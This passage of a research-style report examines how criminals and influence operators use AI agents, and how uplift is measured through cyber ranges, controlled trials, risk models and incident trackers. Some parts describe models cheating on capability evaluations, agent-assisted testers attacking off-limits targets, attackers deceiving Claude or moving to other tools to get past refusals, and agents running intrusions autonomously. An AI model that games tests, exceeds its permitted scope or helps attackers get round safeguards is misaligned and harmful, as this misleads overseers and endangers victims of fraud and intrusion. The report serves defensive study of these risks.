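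This operation came closer to automating all of the trust-building step than anything the insiders had described. That may be a sign that the cost barrier has fallen, since access to models was already getting cheaper in 2025. It could also reflect a different business model. A dating app brings users to the fraudster, who can make money from many short conversations, while romance-baiting depends on taking large sums from a few victims. Anthropic banned the accounts, gave Apple and Google information about the apps, and shared its findings with the other laboratories whose models the network had used for smaller jobs.

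### Getting the money and moving it

In romance-baiting, workers must pass a victim on to senior specialists after gaining the victim's trust. The specialists bring the victim onto a fake investment site, show early gains and often allow a real withdrawal to make the site look genuine. They then press for larger payments. When the victim tries to withdraw the money, the specialists invent fees or technical problems and demand more. Losses often reach tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

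Insiders consistently called this last stage too important to hand to a machine. It is short, and one mistake can waste weeks of work. The specialist has to improvise, and to notice and overcome hesitation. Gressel and colleagues expect syndicates to keep people in this role even if agents take over everything before it. But their prediction is based on what criminals thought of AI up to 2025, and a syndicate whose agents reliably build trust might well let them try this stage too.

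Scam syndicates also have to launder the money, which they do through long chains of transactions. According to Gressel and colleagues, they laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts in four years. AI has helped build some of the tools for making money from theft. In one of Anthropic's cases, a French-speaking criminal used a stolen key to a company's AI account to continue developing an online shop for stolen payment cards. But the criminal still owned and ran the shop, and there is no comparable case of an agent managing the laundering.

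### Deepfakes and agents

News coverage of AI fraud often concentrates on deepfakes, which are AI-generated images, recordings or videos that imitate a real person. A fraudster who uses a deepfake on a video call is still doing the deceiving personally. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), an online tracker of reported attacks, accordingly lists the January 2024 fraud against the engineering company Arup, in which criminals used a deepfake video call in Hong Kong, among the cases where AI "assisted a human". It classes attempts to impersonate the chief executives of Ferrari and the advertising company WPP in the same way.

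An agent can hold a conversation without a human operator, deciding what to say next and talking to thousands of people at the same time. Criminals can combine agents with deepfakes, which make individual calls more convincing. Romance scammers routinely use face-swapping in brief video calls to "prove" who they are, and an agent could handle the chat between calls. However, the dating-app network used real people for live video, so it evidently still considered them worth paying for.

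### Reported losses

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) is the best official source on the cost of AI-related fraud. The Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects the public's reports of online crime for the bureau, and this was its first annual report to count AI-related losses separately. According to the trade news site PPC Land, 22,364 of the 1,008,597 complaints filed in 2025 referred to AI, and these accounted for more than $893 million of the $20.877 billion in total losses.

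AI featured in about 2% of complaints and 4% of losses in the FBI's cybercrime statistics. The average AI-related complaint involved about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that $632 million of the AI-related losses came from investment scams, which cost victims more than any other type of crime in the statistics, with or without AI. The higher average therefore doesn't mean that AI doubles what a fraudster can take.

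The FBI gives these totals for the types of fraud most relevant to agents:

| Type of crime | Losses reported in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion |
| Business email compromise, in which criminals use a trusted business email identity to obtain payments | $3 billion |
| Fake technical or customer support | $2.1 billion |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $929 million |
| Impersonation of government | $797.9 million |

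Romance-baiting could fall under either investment or romance fraud, so neither line shows what it costs.

Older people lost the most. AARP, an American organisation for older people, reports that people aged 60 and over lost $7.7 billion in 2025, about 60% more than the year before. That was about 37% of all reported losses, whether or not AI was involved.

The FBI says that its count of AI-related crime may be too low. Victims often can't tell whether a person or a program wrote to them, and a convincing agent gives them no reason to suspect a program. The count might also include complaints where the fraudster didn't use AI, for instance if they only advertised a fake investment in it. A mention of AI in a complaint doesn't show whether the fraudster used a deepfake, a translated message or an agent that ran the whole conversation. The figures cover complaints made to an American agency,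 so they are of little use for estimating losses in the EU.

### The Russian and Iranian campaigns of October 2026

Like fraudsters, people who run influence campaigns invent identities that seem trustworthy and use them to approach strangers, but they aim to persuade or anger people rather than take their money. They need an audience, which a language model can't supply by itself. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two cases, one from Russia and one from Iran.

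OpenAI calls the Russian campaign "Dark Clark", after Mia Clark, the invented head of a supposed think tank called the Social Research Center. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the centre claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. It hired local people, who apparently did its research in good faith, unaware that they worked for Russians. These people, rather than ChatGPT, produced most of what the centre published.

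The operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. They also used it for internal reports, in which they discussed wages, hiring and firing. OpenAI concluded from those reports that the Russians controlled the centre and were not merely observing it. The campaign mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, and also interfered in Argentine and Bolivian politics.

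Some of the campaign's false stories spread widely. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) describes a TikTok video that falsely claimed Ecuador's government was recruiting citizens to fight for Ukraine. The campaign also circulated a fake recording of the Ukrainian consul insulting Ecuadorians. During protests in Bolivia in May, it released a recording in which a supposed employee of the state water company warned that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government issued a denial.

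OpenAI found signs that the campaign was connected to Politology, an organisation that took over influence work from the late Yevgeny Prigozhin's Wagner Group. OpenAI didn't attribute the campaign to a Russian state body.

The Iranian campaign, "Bogus Bylines", used seven invented journalists to offer articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran to real publications. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, the earliest from July 2025. Most were small or medium-sized outlets, although one had nearly two million followers on Facebook. The operators used ChatGPT to improve the articles, draft the pitches to editors and produce batches of social media comments in English and Persian. The comments attracted few likes or replies. OpenAI thought the operation resembled a commercial one working for a client, but did not identify who was behind it.

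OpenAI rates the impact of campaigns from 1 to 6, and few score above 2. It gave the Russian campaign a 5 and the Iranian one a 4. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) adds that the operators claimed in internal reports that they had drawn a response from a member of the European Parliament. Such reports are poor evidence on their own, since the people who write them want to impress their superiors. OpenAI did its own checks and found that stories placed in established media seemed to reach more people than posts from fake accounts.

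The ratings describe how far a message travelled, which is easier to establish than whether it changed anyone's mind. DiResta (2026) points out in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can increase the quantity and quality of influence campaigns, but their effect on public opinion remains in question. The Bolivian denial shows that officials took the rumour seriously, but not how many people in La Paz believed it, and it may have reached some who had never heard the recording.

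OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. OpenAI had exposed a similar Russian effort in August. Neither case shows an agent running a campaign. OpenAI compared both to complex operations from before the AI age, and said they "used AI to make some of the workflows easier".

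### More automation, smaller audiences

Anthropic's September report describes campaigns that relied much more heavily on automation. A French advertising agency used Claude to produce articles for about 70 fake news sites, either writing them from scratch or rewriting real journalism. Software requested the articles in a fixed format so that the agency could publish them automatically under the names of invented journalists. Some stories appeared in opposite political versions for different readers, and the agency seemed to take whichever side a customer paid for. More than 250 fake accounts commented on the articles.

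In another case, a technology company in Istanbul used Claude to build and run an election-manipulation service aimed at Malaysia. The service used census and electoral data to profile voters in all 222 constituencies and managed about a thousand fake accounts. It also produced false allegations against an opposition politician. Its own dashboard recorded millions of views and likes, but Anthropic couldn't verify those figures.

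A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to write material for a local radio station, which already had an audience and broadcast the material daily. Anthropic links this operator to Politology as well. As in Latin America, the operator also used the AI to help manage local staff. It wrote employment contracts that required political loyalty and advised on which employees to keep.

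Anthropic measures reach on the Breakout Scale, which also has six categories. A campaign in the lowest stays within one community on one platform. The last three ratings below are Anthropic's and the first two OpenAI's:

| Campaign | Work done by AI | How it reached people | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian think tank in Latin America | Fake documents, audio scripts, internal reports | Local staff, social media, news coverage | 5 |
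| Iranian fake journalists | Edited articles, pitches, comments | About a dozen real publications | 4 |
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Scripts, posts, contracts, staff assessments | Daily radio broadcasts, Telegram, local news outlets | 4 |
| French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | Its own websites and accounts | 2 |
| Election service aimed at Malaysia | Voter profiles, fake accounts, rewritten news | Its own accounts and news site | 2 |

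The two most automated campaigns reached the fewest people. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, and Anthropic interrupted the French network before it could build an audience. But the pattern fits what OpenAI found about Rybar, a Russian network that used ChatGPT to draft and translate posts. Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks* reports that the impact depended more on the reach and coordination of the accounts than on AI-generated content alone. Thousands of articles have little effect if nobody visits the websites, while a radio station or a careless editor gives a propagandist access to an audience that already trusts the source.

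Influence campaigns may gain less from agents than fraud does, because a propagandist usually needs a message to spread from person to person, and most of the automated material did not. Fraudsters need only a few of the people they contact to respond, and can make money from each conversation separately.

### Operations aimed at individuals

Some operators also use AI against individuals. In one case reported by Anthropic, operators copied a real activist's account and used the copy to hold live conversations with his contacts inside Iran. They also kept profiles of other Iranians that included their arrest histories. This kind of deception can work with a small audience, because a single contact who trusts the false account could reveal a name or a meeting place.

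OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who used invented personas of US residents and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer's criticism of the United States. They also asked ChatGPT for code to log in to several social media platforms automatically and manage interactions there. Such software has ordinary uses in marketing, so a provider can't easily judge the request without knowing who the accounts belong to.

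A model's refusal doesn't always end a campaign. In an earlier case, a Chinese influence operator's plans included mass-reporting dissidents' accounts to get platforms to remove them. Digital Watch notes that related efforts continued with other tools after the model refused. Based on the same operator, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) concludes that attackers may use different models at different points in their work, so one provider often sees only part of what they are doing.

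## Tests and controlled trials of what agents add to an attacker

Uplift is the difference between what an attacker achieves with an AI system and what the same attacker would achieve without it. Records of break-ins, frauds and influence campaigns show that attackers use agents, but they rarely show what the same people would have managed without them. For example, the criminal who used Claude to help steal data from at least 17 organisations in 2025 might have stolen from some of them anyway. Because nobody can observe the same real attack with and without AI, researchers estimate uplift from tests of the agents, trials with volunteers and statistical models.

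### The arithmetic of uplift

A hypothetical gang makes 50 attempts a year to break into companies and succeeds 2% of the time. With an agent, it makes 200 attempts a year and succeeds 4% of the time.

| | Attempts | Success rate | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the agent | 50 | 2% | 1 |
| With the agent | 200 | 4% | 8 |

The gang makes four times as many attempts and each is twice as likely to work, so it can expect eight times as many successes (4 × 2 = 8). A researcher who measured only the success rate would report a doubling and miss the effect of the extra attempts.

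Two more factors turn successes into harm across society:

expected harm per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

An agent can raise any of the four. It may draw in people who would never have tried an attack, or let an experienced gang attack a richer company than it previously dared to.

The result also depends on the attacker's skill and what other tools they have. An agent saves a few hours for a specialist who could do the job in an afternoon, but it lets a beginner carry out an attack they could never have managed alone. Attackers without access to a particular model still have search engines, ordinary hacking tools and other companies' models, so a new model adds less if a similar one is already easy to get.

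### What different studies can measure

A capability test measures whether an agent can complete a task without human help. Researchers can repeat the test on every new model, and the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to run evaluations of this kind. But a capability test involves no attacker, so it doesn't measure how much the agent would help one.

A controlled trial gives the same task to people with AI and people without it. If the researchers assign people to the two groups at random, or match them by skill first, the difference between the groups' results directly measures uplift. That measurement applies only to the people, task and models tested, and the models may be out of date by the time the results appear.

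Some experiments with a comparison group don't measure uplift. The romance-baiting experiment by Gressel and colleagues, for example, tested how well an agent could replace a scammer, not how much a scammer gains by working with one.

Risk models combine data with expert judgement to estimate the damage attackers could do with AI. They can cover attacks that nobody could ethically stage, such as sabotage of a power station, but their results depend on the experts' guesses.

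### Cyber ranges, April to December 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, publishes some of the most detailed capability tests. It uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for testing attacks.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers a model Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. The main test was The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to complete takeover. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, finishing in three of its ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

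The Last Ones has weak security, no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company systems once it had access to the network. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish the simulation, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A newer version of Mythos Preview then did better than the first version. It also completed Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system, according to the news story *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

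AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. In earlier ranges, the designers deliberately included a weak path for the models to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that Zero Energy has none, because AISI wanted to see whether a model could find its own way through a properly designed network.

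AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports a test in which two OpenAI models had to gain administrative control of the systems in a company's research division. AISI told the models nothing about how to do it, and they succeeded in every run they completed.

| Range | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
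| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI said both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour it had not seen in its ranges before. Henry de Zoete, its chief executive, wrote that AISI had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

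The cost of a run affects how many attempts an attacker can make, as well as their success. At $168 a run, $10,000 pays for about 60 runs. This covers only the use of the model. An attacker would also have to find targets, get into their networks and obtain a model that will carry out the attack.

### How far the range results carry over to real networks

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the Zero Energy tests, so the results show what the models can do rather than what a member of the public could get them to do. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists several other conditions that made the task easier:

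- The network had automatic protection on its machines, but no security team and no AI system responded to the attack. A median run of 15.4 hours would have given an alert team time to act.
- The models started with more access than AISI had intended. An error in the router's configuration let them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines that faced the outside.
- AISI had turned off some of Windows' built-in protections because they didn't work well in the simulation.
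- The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

Other differences between the range and a real company's network could make attacks easier or harder in practice. Zero Energy is small and runs entirely on the company's own premises, whereas most organisations use cloud services, and a cloud provider might stop an attack that worked in the range. Zero Energy also has no real users or forgotten old systems, which might offer easier ways into a real company. AISI noted that a bigger budget, better supporting software or a person steering the agent could improve the results. It didn't measure uplift, meaning how much the models would help a human attacker.

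GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, but every run was against the same network, with the same router error. The runs show that the model could repeat this attack reliably. Measuring how often it would break into other companies' networks of this standard would require tests on many different networks.

The jump from no successes with GPT-5.6 Sol to complete success with GPT-6 Astra may also exaggerate the difference between the two models, because a model that gets stuck at the last obstacle fails the range, as does one that gets nowhere. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports results for both models on sets of separate challenges. On real software and hardware, the success rate rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top category,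 "Elite". This is still a large improvement, but it looks more gradual than the result on Zero Energy, and GPT-6 Astra failed most of the medium and hard challenges.

Test scores also depend on how much computing power the evaluator allows. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the much harder Zero Energy test used 73.1 million tokens. Models can also pass a test by cheating. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found this in all its cyber capability evaluations, so a pass rate can overstate what a model would achieve against a real target.

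AISI says the results support OpenAI's judgement that both Astra models reach its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. OpenAI defines a model as reaching that threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is evidence mainly of the second ability, since the models worked out their own attack on one hardened network.

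### AgentHarm and the willingness to help

An attacker who uses a model on its provider's servers needs the model to comply. AgentHarm, a benchmark that Andriushchenko and colleagues published in 2025, measures whether agents comply with malicious requests that take several actions to carry out. An agent would score low if it always refused or couldn't complete the tasks. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports that AgentHarm's scoring combines automatic checks with a language model's judgement.

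AgentHarm has no comparison group, so a high score doesn't measure uplift. An agent may agree to do something the attacker could easily have done alone. The benchmark's requests are also openly malicious, while the operators in the 2025 espionage campaign got Claude to work for them by deceiving it about their purpose. A model could refuse every request in the benchmark and still be deceived in this way. The original scores describe the models and safeguards tested at the time, so they are now only of historical interest.

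Lichkovski and colleagues' own benchmark measures whether agents stay within EU law when carrying out ordinary requests. Its 600 requests cover six areas, including data protection and consumer protection, and an agent can fulfil each request lawfully or unlawfully. The best of the seven models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, stayed within the law in about 55% of cases, and the worst, Alibaba's Qwen3 14B, in about 38%. Giving Gemini the text of the relevant laws made almost no difference. Since none of the users asked for anything illegal, these figures concern unprompted harm and do not measure how the models would respond to a criminal's orders.

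Refusals offer less protection when attackers can run an open-weight model themselves. AISI found in 2026 that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks.

### A trial with penetration testers

In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) directly measured how much an agent helps people break into networks. They matched 40 people in 20 pairs, mainly by penetration-testing experience. One person in each pair, chosen at random, could use a coding agent running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, while the other could use no language model. Each participant had eight hours to attack the permitted parts of an identical copy of a test network.

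The participants reported the weaknesses they had found and exploited. The researchers checked these findings against the evidence, and security experts rated each from 1 point (information with no demonstrated impact) to 8 points (complete control of a machine or its main function).

| Result | With the agent | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of valid findings | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Average score | 66.0 | 26.8 |
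| People with a finding in the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| People who attacked something off limits | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with the agent had both more findings and a higher score, which would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

For an attacker, the most important result is probably access to the internal network, where companies keep their more valuable systems. The agent raised the share of participants who reached it from 15% to 65%, a little over four times. The exact ratio is uncertain because only three people got there without the agent, and if two more had, it would have been 2.6. The agent made no difference to success at the first stage, since all 40 participants gained a foothold in the outer part of the network.

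Skill still mattered a lot. The highest individual score, 158, went to someone without the agent, while the best score with it was 135. People without the agent also found 16 weaknesses that nobody in the other group found, 11 of which the experts rated high or critical.

The researchers also let the agent attack the network alone. It produced 22 findings and scored 76, well above the average for people without AI, but it never got into the internal network, as most people who used it did. A test of the agent alone would therefore have missed the most serious thing it could help someone do. However, this comparison rests on a single run by the agent, and the Zero Energy results show that stronger models can get deep into a network without a person.

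The people in the trial intervened in their agents' work 1,131 times, or about 57 times each, and in nearly half of these interventions they told the agent what to do next. The stage of the attack with the largest share of interventions, 31%, was extending it beyond the first entry. In the espionage campaign, too, people kept control of the decisions to move further into a network. The assisted group's results therefore come from an agent and an experienced person working together, and can't show what a beginner would have achieved with the agent.

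Participants with the agent made 505 attempts against off-limits targets, compared with eight by the others, although four people accounted for 87% of the 505. This is a serious problem for a company that hires testers. Criminals aren't bound by such limits, but they might be easier to notice if their agent enters irrelevant systems.

The trial's scoring gave no credit for staying hidden or getting data out, both of which a thief needs to do. The researchers also chose a model that would seldom interrupt authorised testing on safety grounds, so the results don't show how much of the gain a provider's safeguards would have prevented.

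Yu and colleagues also surveyed 167 people with experience of penetration testing, of whom 159 had used language models for it in the past year. Of those users, 87% said they still had to intervene at some point, and 75% said they checked the output substantially before building on it. Checking takes time, which reduces uplift. In an earlier study that Yu and colleagues cite, Basque and colleagues examined reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from its finished code). They found that the benefit of AI varied with the user's expertise and that unreliable answers could offset it.

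### Evidence on novices

Many warnings about AI and crime concern untrained people becoming dangerous. The best-known trials of novices come from biology, where the worry is that AI could help someone make a biological weapon.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on five laboratory tasks that together modelled reverse genetics, a set of techniques for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, and all participants had four hours of training in using them beforehand.

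The participants with AI did not do significantly better at completing the core set of tasks, meaning that the gap between the groups was small enough to have plausibly arisen by chance. The models may still have helped a little, because a trial of this size can miss a modest effect. A capability test might have suggested a large danger, since a model can give the right procedure while the person following it makes mistakes at the bench. The trial used models from mid-2025, and AI has improved so much since then that the result may not hold today.

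Novices gained far more on biology tasks they could do at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On one coding task, novices averaged 0.778 with the models and 0.167 with only ordinary internet access.

Hacking is probably closer to the computer-based tasks than to laboratory work. An agent can run the commands itself, so a beginner doesn't need manual skill or practical experience to carry out its plan. However, the questions in that study had answers the researchers knew in advance, and a real network may respond in ways that a beginner can't interpret. A fair test would have beginners attack a cyber range, some with a current agent and some without.

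### A model of the expected damage

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to turn evidence about AI capabilities into an estimate of harm. Their work, led by the research organisation SaferAI, covers nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each goes through the same stages:

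1. The researchers estimate the number of attackers, attempts per attacker each year, chance of success and damage per success in a world where AI gives no real help. They use past cases and statistics, which an expert reviews.
2. They measure AI capability with two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that companies had paid people to find.
3. Estimators judge how each of the four factors would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty.
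4. A computer repeatedly draws values from the ranges that the estimators gave and combines them, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation.

The output is the expected economic damage per year, with an uncertainty range. Comparing it with the damage in a world without AI gives the uplift.

The model calculates an attack's chance of success by multiplying the success rates of its steps, because it assumes that the attack fails if any required step fails. If an attack has five steps and each works 80% of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). If AI raises each step to 90%, the figure rises to 59% (0.9⁵), nearly double. The model leaves out the fact that real attackers can often recover from a failed step by trying another route.

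Murray and colleagues found that the AI systems available at the time provided uplift in seven of the nine scenarios. The uplift would be considerably higher with a system that could reliably solve every task in both benchmarks. None of the four factors explained most of the uplift across the scenarios, and neither weak nor strong attackers consistently benefited more. AI helped most with gaining access, running malicious code and causing the final damage.

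These findings depend on a small amount of human judgement. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI in one scenario. For the rest, the researchers had language models play the experts, and a human expert checked for implausible answers. Where the researchers could compare the two, the language models gave similar estimates for the chance of success but often much lower ones for quantities, such as the number of attempts. The human experts also disagreed most about quantities. In the example of the invented gang, the fourfold rise in attempts would therefore be harder to estimate than the doubling of the success rate.

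The benchmarks don't test persuasion, so the estimates for phishing depend partly on how well AI solves technical puzzles. The model also assumes that attackers can fully use an AI system's dangerous capabilities, either by defeating its safeguards or by modifying an open-weight model, and this tends to raise the estimates. On the other hand, the researchers based their picture of current AI on 2025 systems, before any model had completed The Last Ones.

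Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions. They published the figures to help experts see which assumptions they disagree about. Counts of real attacks could settle some of those disagreements, particularly about whether attackers now make more attempts.

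## What records of real attacks show about speed, scale and skill

Nobody has a full count of attacks that use AI. The broadest evidence comes from a public tracker of published reports, a study of accounts Anthropic banned, and logs that attackers accidentally left online. Security companies also publish figures on how many attacks they handle and how fast intruders move, but these usually cover all attacks, with or without AI.

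### A tracker of published reports

The security writer Daniel Miessler (2026), in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, announced a tracker that he had built to find out how much attackers really use AI. By 17 November 2026 the tracker, *AI Hacking Incidents*, listed 289 reported attacks since January 2023. In 197 of them AI assisted a person, in 67 it worked semi-autonomously, and in 25 it ran the attack on its own. Miessler groups the 67 and the 25 together as attacks in which AI did attack work:

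| Year | Reported attacks | AI did attack work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

Each report has a grade for the strength of the evidence that the attacker used AI:

- **Confirmed** (146 reports): the model's provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that the attacker used AI, and has evidence such as the provider's records or recovered conversations.
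- **Strong** (110): a credible security company or agency infers it from traces, such as code that a language model appears to have written.
- **Suspected** (33): AI use is plausible, but the evidence is thin, second-hand or based on the attacker's own claim.

The grades don't show whether an attack succeeded or whether AI made any difference. For instance, a 2024 attempt to imitate the voice of the chief executive of LastPass, a password-management company, counts as confirmed. Only 57 of the 289 reports have two or more independent publishers, while 201 depend on one and the rest are known only from incident databases.

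The number of reports differs from the number of attacks. Each entry covers one operation, so a campaign against 30 organisations counts once, as does a single fake phone call. Attacks that nobody noticed or wrote about don't appear. The yearly totals also rise when more companies publish reports on AI misuse, even if attackers behave as before.

The share of attacks in which AI did the work is more informative than the totals, but it depends on what publishers think is worth reporting. By 2026, agents breaking into a network were much more newsworthy than a criminal using a chatbot to tidy up an email, so the rise from 0% to 45% is probably exaggerated. Some of the rise must be real, because several companies have separately described operations run largely by agents, and the tracker has no comparable cases from 2023 or 2024.

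Other incident databases have similar problems. The OECD's monitor recorded Anthropic's study of 832 accounts as a single entry, *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Escalate, Lowering Barriers for Hackers* (2026). The AI Incident Database relies on people submitting cases, though MIT uses a language model to sort the reports by type and severity of harm.

### Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers summarised what each account had done, then matched the activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. This gave them 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

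These are only some of the accounts Anthropic banned during the year. Guru and colleagues chose the ones with enough detail to classify, so the sample can't show how common each type of attacker is. It also leaves out attackers who used other companies' models and those Anthropic didn't catch.

Most of the attackers used Claude to prepare attacks. Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67%) used it to develop malicious software, while only 54 (6.5%) used it to move from one machine to another inside a network. Over the year, use of Claude shifted somewhat towards work inside networks, as searches for valid user accounts there rose by 8.9% and phishing fell by 8.6%.

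Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score is the sum of the threat posed by the person, the model's contribution to the harm they asked for, and the actual or potential impact. Risk formulas often multiply such factors, so a zero for any one makes the total zero. Adding them instead let the researchers give a high score to someone who had built working malware but had no known victim. The score therefore measures how worrying an account's activity was and does not predict whether an attack would succeed.

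The share of accounts with a medium score or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. If Anthropic became better at spotting serious attackers, the share would rise even if attackers' behaviour did not change.

Attackers' technical skill was only weakly related to their risk score. The researchers removed skill from the score, so that it wouldn't be compared with itself, and found a correlation of 0.28. Differences in skill therefore accounted for only about 8% (0.28 squared) of the variation in the rest of the score. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the study, the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

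The accounts that used Claude to move through networks had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Part of this gap may come from the scoring method, which weights such techniques heavily. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign used 30 techniques, about as many as each of dozens of medium-risk accounts, but scored the full 100. Guru and colleagues attribute its score to the way it linked those techniques into an operation that Claude could run largely by itself.

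### Logs that attackers left online

Cisco's security research group, Talos, studied records from attackers' own computers, including conversations with AI tools, instruction files and stolen data. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the attackers had exposed this material by mistake, so more careful attackers are probably missing from the records. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026), published in August, presents the results as a set of case studies with no overall count. In some cases, Talos couldn't tell whether the person was a criminal or a security tester working with permission.

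Biasini concludes that people's existing skill largely determined what they achieved with AI. Beginners produced malicious programs that worked but did little, and they didn't know how to improve them. One person hoping to earn rewards for reporting flaws kept telling the model to try harder and be creative, but couldn't suggest where to look. Other operators had far more capable systems. In one case, agents took attacks from reconnaissance to lasting access without human action, and the operators broke into a series of organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia. Across the cases, the models' safeguards often failed to stop the work.

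Several people were skilled in one area and weak in another. A French speaker used AI to turn public research on a known flaw into an automated system for stealing credentials. Its target list had 9,180 internet-connected machines, and it collected data from 54 (about 0.6%). Talos rated this person a novice-to-intermediate programmer but an intermediate operator of systems and attacks.

Another person knew the bulk email business well but could barely program. AI built and ran a mailing platform for them that was designed to handle tens of millions of records. The platform kept breaking down, and AI spent much of its time repairing faults its own earlier changes had caused. Biasini still judged that AI had greatly extended what this person could do.

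### Faster attackers or new attackers

Security researchers disagree about whether agents mainly speed up familiar attacks or also let people carry out attacks they could never have mounted before. The answer affects what defenders should expect, because existing attackers who work faster still have familiar methods and aims, while newcomers could be far more numerous and might attack for reasons that professionals wouldn't.

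Research presented around the Black Hat security conference in August 2026 suggests that attacks are getting faster but still use familiar methods. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) summarises several studies in which attackers relied mainly on phishing, stolen credentials, exposed services and configuration mistakes. In one set of completed investigations, 75% involved the abuse of identities or access rights. The attacks on Japanese companies followed the same pattern.

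Anthropic's study is the main evidence that AI is enabling new attackers. Anthropic says that work inside a network once required technical knowledge, and that AI can now do it for less skilled people. Guru and colleagues saw more people of low and medium skill using Claude in live operations during the second half of the year. The increase in searches for user accounts is consistent with this, but it covers everyone in the sample, so it could also come from experts doing more.

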